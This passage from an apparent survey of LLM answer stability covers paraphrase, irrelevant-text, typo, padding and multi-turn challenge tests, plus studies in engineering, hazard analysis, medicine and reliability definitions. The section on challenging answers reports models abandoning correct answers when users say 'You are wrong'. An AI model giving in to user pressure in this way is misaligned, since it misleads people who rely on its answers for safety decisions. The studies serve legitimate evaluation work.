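The figures for the factual sets need careful reading because these sets use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, but 47.2% of them had conflicting grades. Nearly all of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The difference matters to users, because a wrong answer can mislead them, but in these cases the model was not answering correctly in one wording and failing in another.

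The arithmetic results avoid that problem, but faulty paraphrases may have inflated their conflict rates. The five models with the fewest conflicts on GSM8K all have rates between 15% and 17%, although they come from two companies and differ greatly in size. Their average accuracy on the reworded questions also fell by a similar amount for each, between 4.3 and 5.6 points. A handful of faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, because every strong model would appear to fail the same ones. Human reviewers doubted some of the paraphrases in this set, so the true conflict rate for the strongest models on school arithmetic is probably below 15%.

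Lunardi and colleagues found a similar amount of variation in answers to multiple-choice questions. On average, the 34 models they tested chose the same option in all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The rest include questions where a model switched only between wrong options, which would not change its grade.

### Adding irrelevant text

A technician may paste a long email above the ventilation question, or ask it at the end of a conversation about something else. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied an extreme version of this by putting meaningless text before each question. They wrote ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each, using made-up words of random letters so that the text contained no information that could help or mislead. They asked every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, at temperature 1, with reasoning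 switched off or set as low as the model allowed.

The questions came from four sets: MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate science), SimpleQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields). The table gives each model's largest result on any of the four. Instability counts changes in either direction, while Worst-tail Degradation here covers only the tenth of questions that worsened most. Both measures have the noise floor subtracted, and all figures are in percentage points.

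| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest Instability | Highest Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

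Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest Instability, 13.6 points on graduate science, but the nonsense text raised its accuracy there by 8.5 points overall, and nobody has explained why. Mistral Large 3 had slightly lower Instability but lost 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the same questions. In general, the tenth of questions that gained most and the tenth that lost most accounted for 88% of the total change.

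Besides nonsense words, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, ordinary web pages and a history of 20 other questions from the same set. Each of these also changed individual answers. The question history caused the highest Instability, which matters for technicians who ask many questions in one conversation. Questions affected by one kind of text tended to be affected by the others, but the correlations were weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

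Adding just ten tokens of nonsense produced measurable changes in both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4, the worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. The correlation between the changes caused by 10 and by 10,000 tokens was only 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5. A tester who looks for fragile questions by adding one line will therefore miss many that fail when a long email is added.

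#### Which questions fail, and how

The affected questions differed almost completely from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The lists of worst-affected questions overlapped by 9% (questions on both lists as a share of those on either), compared with 5% expected by chance. A list of fragile questions found with one model is therefore no use for testing another. The differences also make it unlikely that the questions themselves are the cause. In one check of this, questions that three judge models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to be affected than the rest.

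A model's own uncertainty was a slightly better guide. If its answers to a question already varied without the added text, the text tended to change its success rate more. The rank correlation was 0.21, with variation and change measured on separate runs. The variation barely predicted whether the success rate would rise or fall. Repeating a question can therefore flag some of the answers at risk from a pasted email, but it will miss most of them.

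Zhang and colleagues also had a model label GPT-5.4's errors on questions whose success rate changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the newly introduced errors were calculation mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a miscount. The share was 43% on graduate science and only 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.4 more often misremembered a fact or applied the wrong rule. On SimpleQA, almost all the new errors were false facts. These labels cover only one model, and another model assigned them, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But the pattern is plausible for a model that has to do arithmetic without writing out the steps.

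Reasoning should help most with errors of that kind, and it did. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both of its instability scores and brought it close to GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high did not further reduce the worst-tail loss. At high effort, the calculation errors had largely gone, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. In the ventilation question, multiplying 6 × 4.38 incorrectly is a calculation error, while using a base-10 logarithm is applying the wrong rule, so extra reasoning may be less likely to fix the logarithm mistake.

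GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but prompting it to work step by step cut its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro. On SimpleQA the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, presumably because working step by step doesn't supply facts the model can't recall.

### Typing errors, layout and the ranking of models

Romanou and colleagues tested the same models on several kinds of change to the questions. Typing errors and other damage to words lowered the scores of every model, including the two commercial ones. Averaged over six multiple-choice sets, the most harmful change of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, GPT-5's by 9.3, and those of the six open models by between 7.1 and 9.4. Ordinary messages contain far fewer errors, so they should lower scores less.

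*Padding* (extra spaces, blank lines or quotation marks at the start and end of a prompt) separated the models much more. The worst padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Claude Opus 4.5's by about two, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's by 16.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. The models had to reply with an option letter, so some of this drop may come from the reply format, as Hua and colleagues would suspect. The drop still matters to anyone who runs a small model inside software that expects a letter.

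Such differences can change which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the ranking differed in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that paraphrasing leaves rankings largely intact. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (the rankings disagree on every pair of models) to 1 (they agree on every pair), and found values above 0.9 on all six of their benchmarks.

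The two results are less opposed than they look, for several reasons:

- **What counts as a change.** The 63% includes any change at all. If two neighbours among six models swap places, the ranking has changed, but the rank correlation that Romanou and colleagues use is still 0.94. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 leaves room for about 28 of them to swap. By the stricter standard, the rankings in the paraphrase study almost certainly changed too.
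- **How far apart the models are.** The 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a change of a few points can't move a model across a gap like that. The six open models were much closer together.
- **What the testers changed.** Lunardi and colleagues only paraphrased. In the other study, paraphrases barely affected the open models' scores, and the rankings changed most under padding. With quotation marks or blank lines, the average rank correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.67. With split words or extra spaces around punctuation, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.91.
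- **How much averaging the testers did.** Lunardi and colleagues drew a random wording for every question, repeated this 1,000 times and ranked the models by their median scores. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered set once, so chance may have caused some of the swaps between close rivals.

Someone choosing between a model that scores 85% and one that scores 60% can probably rely on a single wording of each question. If the models score within a few points of each other, stray quotation marks in the prompt may change which one scores higher, so the tester should compare them on prompts formatted as they will be in the real system.

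### Challenging the answer

Users also question answers. A technician who expected ten minutes might reply "Are you sure?" to an answer of "26.3 minutes." That question adds no information about the room, so the model should not change a correct answer in response.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested two small, older models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on multiple-choice questions. After the first answer, they sent the same short challenge nine times in a row, at temperature zero. The table shows accuracy on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, for the first answer and the worst later one.

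| Challenge | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Picking the worst of nine turns exaggerates the loss somewhat, because accuracy fluctuated between turns. But in a control where the researchers simply repeated each of 500 questions to Gemini nine times in one conversation, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the challenge rather than the length of the conversation.

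A smaller test challenged the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o in five ways, each time also rewording the question. When the challenge was "You are wrong", Haiku's accuracy on MathQA fell from 80.4% to 50.0%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, fell from 89.5% to 84.1%. Because the two models answered different question sets, it is hard to say how much of the difference between these drops is due to the models. The rewording may have contributed to both drops, but it probably wasn't the main cause for Haiku, which lost only about nine or ten points when the same kind of rewording came with a gentler challenge.

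He and colleagues describe the process with a simple model. Let a be the current accuracy, p the chance that a challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one, and q the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy after the next challenge is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q,

and if the challenges go on for ever it settles at q/(p + q), wherever it started. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly, gives up a right answer after 10% of challenges and corrects a wrong one after 5%. One challenge brings its accuracy down to 73%, and endless challenges would bring it down to 33%.

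The formula also explains why the challenges raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam from about 10% by about two points. When nearly every answer is wrong, even random switching will correct some of them. A fall in accuracy after a challenge therefore doesn't prove that the model is giving in to the user, since random switching would also lower the accuracy of a model that started out mostly right. The stronger effect of "You are wrong" on Haiku is better evidence of giving in.

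The long-run figures are less reliable than the nine-turn ones. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the formula predicts an eventual accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy the researchers observed was 36.4%. The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to switch its answer on every question, but it probably switches much less often on easy questions than on hard ones. Few users would challenge an answer nine times, so the useful figures for the technician are p and q after one or two challenges. A tester should report p and q separately, because a model that never changes its answer would have a perfect p but would never correct a mistake that the user had spotted.

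### Do better models remove the problem?

Mikaelson and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence. They gave fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, their choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Instability generally fell with each generation, apart from a few setbacks around GPT-5.4, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. They also tested four current models from different companies. The table shows how far each model's estimated point of indifference moved, in tokens of play money, for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. A higher number means a less stable model.

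| What the testers changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| An added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the reply | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

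Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every measure. The first row is a standard deviation and the others are gaps between estimates, so larger values mean less stability. The paper's text calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models", but this must be a slip. The same passage goes on to describe the other three as having "near-zero instability", and a later section lists those three, without Opus 5, as almost perfectly stable.

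The zeros also slightly overstate how stable the models are. The guaranteed sums rose in steps of one token, so a smaller shift could go undetected. For rewritten prompts and added sentences, the scores also leave out the most variable fifth of the estimates. This is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but a safety test needs to find the rare phrasings that sharply change a model's answers.

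A larger concern is that the gamble may be too easy. A model that calculates that half of 20 is 10 and picks the option with the bigger number will answer the same way however the tester phrases the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is why newer models are steadier. Older models came closer to the calculated answer when they saw all the choices together or explained their thinking first, both of which make the calculation easier. In more realistic stories, stability depended on whether it was clear which rule to apply. Answers barely changed when a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, but small changes in the prompt shifted them noticeably when the model had to decide how much caution was appropriate.

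If that explanation is right, the full ventilation question should be among the stable ones, because it leads to one formula. The version that leaves out the target and the mixing should be unstable, because the model has to choose its own assumptions each time. Opus 5's variation may have the same cause. It was more cautious and more sensitive to context than the other models, so it may have worked through the choice again each time, while the others just calculated. Because the gamble has no correct answer, this variation doesn't show that Opus 5 would be less stable on a calculation. The newer Opus 5.5 wasn't in the stability comparison, but it refused very often in the study's other tests, and a model that consistently refuses can also be very stable.

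Stable answers on one gamble didn't carry over to others either. When the researchers raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to mildly cautious, giving up about 8% of that value for certainty.

#### Size and training

Within one family, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) tend to be steadier. In the paraphrase tests of Faghih and colleagues, the share of school arithmetic questions with conflicting grades fell from 47.6% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, at 0.6 billion parameters, to 20.8% at 8 billion, then only to 16.5% at 32 billion. Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because the weakest ones gave the same wrong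 answer to every wording.

Size is a poor guide to robustness when comparing models from different families. Bogavelli and colleagues stress that Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, scored higher for robustness than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times as large. Part of that lead comes from how they calculated the score. The published totals match an average of six figures, one of which is the score for sending the same prompt twice, on which Ministral did best of all. The table shows that figure separately from the average for the five kinds of change: small edits to the text, a different order of instructions, a different output format, another language, and a mixture of languages. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the replies did not differ in both content and quality.

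| Model | Same prompt twice | Average for five kinds of change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.9 | 87.5 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 84.9 | 8.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 87.5 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 96.6 | 79.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 64.9 | 27.9 |

For a user who only wants replies of even quality, the middle column is the relevant one, and Ministral is still ahead of gpt-oss-120b there. The last column is closer to perturbation stability because it removes the variation that occurs without any perturbation, and in that column gpt-oss-120b is ahead. The difference between these two models is uncertain because gpt-oss-120b's results for reordered instructions varied widely between runs. The difference between Ministral and Llama is fairly certain. Llama lost more than twice as much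 as Ministral even though they are the same size, so something other than size, most likely training, must explain the difference.

Newer and more accurate models aren't always more stable. In the tests with nonsense text, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro without the added text (81.2% and 80.2%), but GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points on its worst tenth of questions, while GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 and the older GPT-4.1 lost 19.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate of the eight models on graduate science and lost only 7.7 points there, but lost 27.4 on short factual questions.

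Further training can make a model's answers less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that their developers had also trained to follow instructions. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, this extra training raised accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the worst-tail loss from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B and the open model Olmo 3 showed the same tendency. The researchers tested these models by measuring the probability of the correct option, not by grading written replies. As the earlier dispute over grading showed, that method can detect changes that no user would see, so the size of the increase may not carry over to ordinary use.

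Most of these tests switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, partly to isolate the effect of the prompt and partly to save money. Many people now use models that reason by default, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that they would see much less instability in calculations than the tables here show. Reasoning doesn't always help this much, though. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, it made far fewer mistakes overall, but the loss from damaged words shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent, but many answers still changed with the wording.

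## How stable models are in engineering, hazard analysis and medicine

Most of the tests described so far used exam questions and trivia. Fewer researchers have tested stability in fields where someone may act on the answer. They changed different things and used different judges, and some of their best-known numbers measure something other than stability.

### Engineering calculations

The engineering problems in *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are the most similar to the ventilation question. The basic tasks require one formula, for example to calculate the energy a drone uses when it draws 200 watts for half an hour. The multi-step tasks require several, for example to decide whether a battery will last over a route that is partly uphill.

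Sixteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered each problem in its original form and in three other versions. The first had new wording, new numbers or both. The second came with the relevant formulas and constants, and the third was a purely mathematical problem with no engineering context. The table gives the average accuracy of the models, none of which is current.

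| Version of the problem | Basic tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| New wording, new numbers or both | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Formulas and constants supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Pure mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The falls from 82.9% to 81.5% and from 66.6% to 61.6% don't measure perturbation stability, because a problem with new numbers usually has a new answer. A model that gets only one of the two versions right hasn't contradicted itself.

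Some of the altered problems may also be harder, because the language model that wrote them was told to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. Many of the originals came from public benchmarks, so some models may have seen them in training. On the multi-step tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost 11.4 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2. Zhou and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that models rely on surface patterns. That could be true of Qwen2.5-7B, but harder problems would also hurt a weak model more than a strong one, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

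Many answers could also have flipped without much change in the averages. If a single model scored 82.9% on the originals and 81.5% on the altered versions, its grade could have changed on anywhere from 1.4% to 35.6% of the problems. The published data include the correct answer to both versions of each problem, so a tester could select the problems whose correct answer stayed the same, check that only the wording had changed, and count the flips among them.

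GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies against the answer key, and a person settled their disagreements. In a manual check of 300 problems, each grader was right more than 98% of the time. The grading rules suit an exam better than a safety decision. They accept answers within 2% on complex calculations, so 25.8 minutes would be marked correct for the ventilation question, although airing the room for that long would leave it at 27.1 ppm. They also accept a calculated number without its unit. A missing unit is fairly harmless for an airing time but dangerous for a dose that could be in milligrams or micrograms.

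To write the pure mathematics version of a problem, the rewriting model had to do the engineering first. In one example, a question about a floating platform that sinks slightly under a load became a single fraction to evaluate. The ventilation question would become "Let t = (60/10) × ln(2,000/25). Find t." On the multi-step tasks, models scored 17.6 points higher on this version than on the altered problems, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 37.3% to 69.4%, so much of the difficulty lay in getting from the description to the formula.

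A tester can use the same method to diagnose instability. If a model's answers vary across wordings of the ventilation question but not when it evaluates the bare formula, the variation probably comes from how the model sets up the problem.

#### Open-ended problems

*EngiBench* also has 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling competitions, such as planning the use of pens on a sheep farm when the number of births is uncertain. The researchers changed the wording of these problems but kept the values and logic, so this part does test stability. Two models scored the answers out of 10, using the competitions' marking schemes as adapted by experts, and people with engineering backgrounds corrected the scores.

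The average score was barely different on the reworded problems, moving from 5.37 to 5.34. Eight models scored higher and eight scored lower, and scores changed by an average of 0.19 points in either direction. That change is hard to interpret, because the human corrections alone shifted scores on the original problems by an average of 0.15 points. Rewording may have had almost no effect, or the scoring may be too coarse to show one.

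### Advice on natural hazards

*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 give to people who plan and run infrastructure, such as hydraulic engineers and transport planners. The 1,412 questions, generated from templates, covered 40 professions and seven hazards, including wildfire, hurricanes and ice storms. The models answered using a search system that gave them the five most relevant summaries from a collection of climate research.

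The study separates the two kinds of change that *EngiBench* mixes. The researchers reworded each question and also made control variants by changing the hazard, the place or both. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-8B judged how consistent the new answers were with the original ones.

For reworded questions, average consistency was between 0.86 and 0.89. It fell when the hazard or the place changed, as it should, but Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. Shomee and colleagues suspect that Gemini gave more generic advice, which is broadly true for any hazard.

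The equivalent for ventilation would be "Air the room thoroughly and check it with a gas meter before going in." This is sensible for any room and fan, but it doesn't help a technician plan the next half hour.

A consistency score of 0.89 doesn't mean that 89% of the answers led to the same decision. The procedure never repeats the original question unchanged, so some of the missing 0.11 may be sampling variation. Rewording a question can also lead the search system to different summaries, so the score reflects the search system and the model together. Users of the system need this combined measure, but it provides little information about the model alone.

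Ten people checked some of the study's measures, but not its consistency scores, on 50 questions, with two people judging each question. Their disagreements show how hard such advice is to judge. The two judges agreed 92% of the time on whether the sources supported an answer's details about the hazard, but only 52% of the time for details about timing. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years". The human judges accepted it because it mentioned a period, but Qwen rejected it because the sources didn't give that range.

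### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers also use models to look for hazards before an accident happens. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a search for the ways a system can cause harm, including when no component has failed (Diemert and Weber, 2023, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*). Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands, then ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or stopped too soon or too late.

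In the ventilation example, one command is "run the fan". It could cause harm if nobody gives it, if the fan only recirculates the room's air, or if a timer stops the fan after 12 minutes. A system with 20 commands has 80 such combinations, and checking them is tedious, so it is an obvious job for a model. The result is a list, so instability mostly means that one run includes a danger that another omits.

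#### Early studies with ChatGPT

The first studies tested how well models performed, with little attention to stability. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts judged a model's results for a simple water heater, partly to see whether their quality fell as the system became more complex.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. Two teams of experts checked the results. When ChatGPT analysed the brake without further help, it missed two dangers listed in a published human analysis: braking when there is no risk of a collision, and braking for too long or too short a time. When experts reviewed each step and asked follow-up questions, the joint analysis found everything in the human one and more.

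The researchers also tried three styles of prompt on 38 commands from the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out STPA's categories raised the share of correct items by about nine percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct items per command than a general-purpose prompt. One prompt contained guidance that the others lacked, so the three were not meaning-preserving variants. ChatGPT answered each version only once, so the study can't show how much the lists would have varied if the same prompt had been repeated.

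Qi and colleagues found no significant effect from adding detail to the system diagram, but this is weak evidence of stability because they had only five commands at the lowest level of detail. Their results were compatible with the lowest level producing anything from about two fewer correct items per command than the highest level to nearly three more. A smaller but more direct sign of instability is that ChatGPT listed six steps when the researchers asked how to apply STPA to the brake and seven when they asked about the electricity system, although the method is the same for both.

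#### Stability as a written requirement

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a program that takes a model through STPA and gives it 21 written principles. Under one principle, the model should give "structurally equivalent analyses" when someone rephrases a question, acknowledge the rephrasing and explain any differences. Under another, it should state its temperature and random seed (a number meant to make the random draws repeatable), say whether identical inputs may give different results, and recommend repeated runs where that matters.

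The principle about rephrasing is difficult to follow in practice. The program sends every request without any history, so a model can't use earlier wordings of the same question. The program's automatic checks cover faults such as vague requirements and unverified standards, but they don't compare analyses of reworded descriptions. An engineer can use the program to compare two analyses, but has to write the second description and start the second run. Disclosing settings is easier to enforce because the program records them automatically.

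Tetteh and colleagues did measure how the analyses varied for other reasons. The table shows some of their results at temperature zero.

| What changed | System under analysis | Unsafe commands listed |
|---|---|---|
| The model (five, from different companies) | Three physical systems, including an infusion pump | Between 45 and 183 per system, on average |
| The seed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | The STPA program itself | 128 in each of three runs |
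| The seed, with Claude Sonnet 4 | The STPA program itself | 253 on average, with a standard deviation of 17 |
| The length of the description (66, 227 or 490 words) | The STPA program itself | 60, 48 and 80 |

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o produced the shortest lists and Claude Sonnet 4 the longest. A list of 45 items can match at most a quarter of a list of 183. The longer list isn't necessarily better, since some of its items may be trivial. Much of the difference in length probably arises early, when each model sketches the system. The program then asks about every command in that sketch, so a model that includes more commands has more questions to answer.

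Changing the length of the description is the closest thing to a rewording test. All three descriptions had the same components, and the longest added detail about how they worked. An engineer would have received 60 unsafe commands from the very short description, 48 from the middle one and 80 from the longest, so more text didn't always produce more items. Each length was run only once with each model, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

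The number of items in a model's answers can also stay steady while the items themselves change. In another experiment, the researchers ran the analysis three times with each of five sets of principles, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With the full set, the standard deviation of the number of unsafe commands was 2.4% of the average, the lowest of the five, and the researchers called this set the most stable. Yet the runs with the full set agreed least on which safety themes appeared, with a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.75 when the models had no principles. Three runs are too few to rank the sets with confidence, but they show that testers should compare the items as well as the totals.

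Comparing items is also difficult. An early version of the program matched them by identifier, and it reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. A later version compares the words in each item, but for most kinds of item its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. A tester who reports that two hazard lists "agree by 40%" therefore needs to say how the items were matched.

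Tetteh and colleagues also withdrew one of their own results. An exploratory run had suggested that the model covered every theme about governing AI tools only when it had the full set of principles, but the pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

#### Do human analysts vary as much?

Two engineers who apply STPA to the same system won't produce identical lists. Qi and colleagues call the method subjective and say experts' opinions can make its results inconsistent, imprecise or biased, but don't give a figure. Tetteh and colleagues had no analyses by practising safety engineers to compare with, and call this comparison the most important check still missing. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether two runs of a model differ more than two engineers do.

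A fairly small experiment could test whether a model's analyses vary more than those of engineers. Five engineers could analyse the ventilation system separately while a model analyses it five times, and researchers could compare all ten lists using the same matching rule. Other experts, who don't know which lists came from the model, could then grade how serious each omission is, because leaving out a noisy fan matters much less than leaving out the recirculation setting.

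The model and the engineers would need the same information, but current tools differ in what they give the model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives it a diagram of the entire system along with the system's losses and hazards, whereas an earlier approach supplied one command at a time. A result from one of these tools may not hold for the other, even if both use the same model.

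### Medicine

Medical researchers can check whether a change in a model's advice is dangerous by comparing the advice with decisions that clinicians have already made. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) did this in *The Medium is the Message*. They altered patients' messages while keeping the clinical facts. They added typing errors or extra spaces to some messages, changed or removed signs of the patient's gender in others, and gave others an uncertain or dramatic tone. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive something such as a laboratory test.

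After the alterations, the models recommended that patients manage at home about 7% to 9% more often. The alterations tended to push the advice towards less care, whereas more erratic models would have recommended more care for some patients and less for others. The equivalent for ventilation would be a model that gave shorter airing times whenever the technician sounded flustered. A flip rate alone would not show the direction of the changes, so a tester should also report how many made the advice less cautious.

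Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name, so swapping them is also a natural way to test stability. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, did this in medical exam questions, using pairs of names that physicians had checked. Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%. The researchers suspected that models had seen some of the original questions in training, which could also explain the drops in *EngiBench*.

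The models in both medical studies are now old, and they chose from a few options instead of writing full advice, so the effects may differ in size in other fields. The same variants are still relevant there, since a technician may also write in a panic or call a solvent by its trade name.

### Fields with little evidence

Stability tests designed for nuclear power, aviation, process safety or electrical work are hard to find. *EngiBench* has categories for nuclear, aerospace, chemical and electrical engineering, but its published results cover only three broad groups. Among these groups, models were least accurate and most sensitive to changes in systems and control, and steadiest in chemical and biological engineering. It would be risky to apply either result to a particular task, such as isolating a pump or checking a flight's fuel.

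The table shows which parts of a stability test the main studies outside medicine included.

| Study | Rewording alone | Changes that should alter the answer | Repeats of the same prompt | Human check of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, calculations | Mixed with new numbers | Mixed with new wording | None reported | A sample, plus disputed grades |
| Zhou and colleagues, open-ended problems | Yes | No | None reported | Yes |
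| Shomee and colleagues, natural hazards | Yes | Yes | None reported | Not for consistency |
| Tetteh and colleagues, hazard analysis | Only longer and shorter descriptions | No | Yes, with different seeds | No |

A good test for one of the neglected fields would include all four, and it would need variants that only a specialist would think of. Suppose that an electrician plans a 30-metre circuit in copper cable of 2.5 square millimetres, with a load of 20 amperes at 230 volts, and asks whether the voltage drop is acceptable. The site's rules allow 5% for sockets and 3% for lighting. Current flows out and back, so the resistance is that of 60 metres of copper:

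60 × 0.0175 / 2.5 = 0.42 ohms.

The drop is 20 × 0.42, or 8.4 volts, which is about 3.7% of the supply. The circuit is acceptable for sockets.

A careful answer might allow for the cable warming up in use. At 70°C the drop would be about 4.4%, which changes the number but not the decision, so the tester should count the two answers as decision-equivalent. Changing "sockets" to "lighting" makes a good control variant, because the numbers stay the same and the answer becomes "no". A paraphrase that mentions "30 metres of conductor in total" halves the resistance and brings the drop down to 1.8%, but someone who doesn't know the trade might approve it as a meaning-preserving variant.

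Other fields have similar traps. Pilots measure height from the ground or from sea level, and they may order fuel by volume but calculate the aircraft's weight in kilograms. A radiation worker may need the dose for one hour or for a whole shift. In a chemical plant, the safe way to open a valve can depend on whether the pipe behind it is empty. Specialists should write these variants, and several specialists should answer a sample of the questions, so that readers can compare the variation in the model's answers with the variation among the people it is supposed to help.

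## From a stability score to a reliability claim

An employer deciding whether technicians may ask a model for airing times needs to know how often its future answers will be wrong. A stability score only describes how much its answers varied in a test. To turn that score into an estimate of future errors, a tester has to define failure, describe how the technicians will use the model, and usually run far more trials than a stability test includes.

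### What a reliability claim contains

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. This definition suits a program that runs continuously, such as one that controls a furnace. Other systems, such as the protection system of a nuclear power station, act only when called on. Engineers rate those by their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the next request ends in a failure.

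A language model also waits for requests, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, count tasks instead of hours. If π is the operational profile, the distribution of the tasks that users send, the reliability over n future tasks is

R(n, π) = the probability that n independent random tasks from π all succeed.

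If a random task succeeds with probability θ, then R(n, π) = θⁿ, and the probability of failure on demand is 1 − θ. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly has a 90% chance of getting the next ten right, but only a 37% chance for the next 100. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) instead defines reliability as one minus the failure probability of a single run, so the same model would have a reliability of 99% however often people used it.

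A complete claim about ventilation might read: "When technicians at this site ask for an airing time in a new conversation, fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 will send them into a room above 50 ppm." It specifies the failure, the users, the conditions, and the permitted failure rate.

A reliability claim has to name the site because the failure rate depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of questions in metric units and 8% of questions that mix feet with litres. It will fail on 0.65% of all questions at a site where 2% of them mix units, and on 3.5% at a site where 40% do. A benchmark with a different mix of questions would give another figure, and none of these figures is the model's "true" reliability.

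### Reliability is not safety

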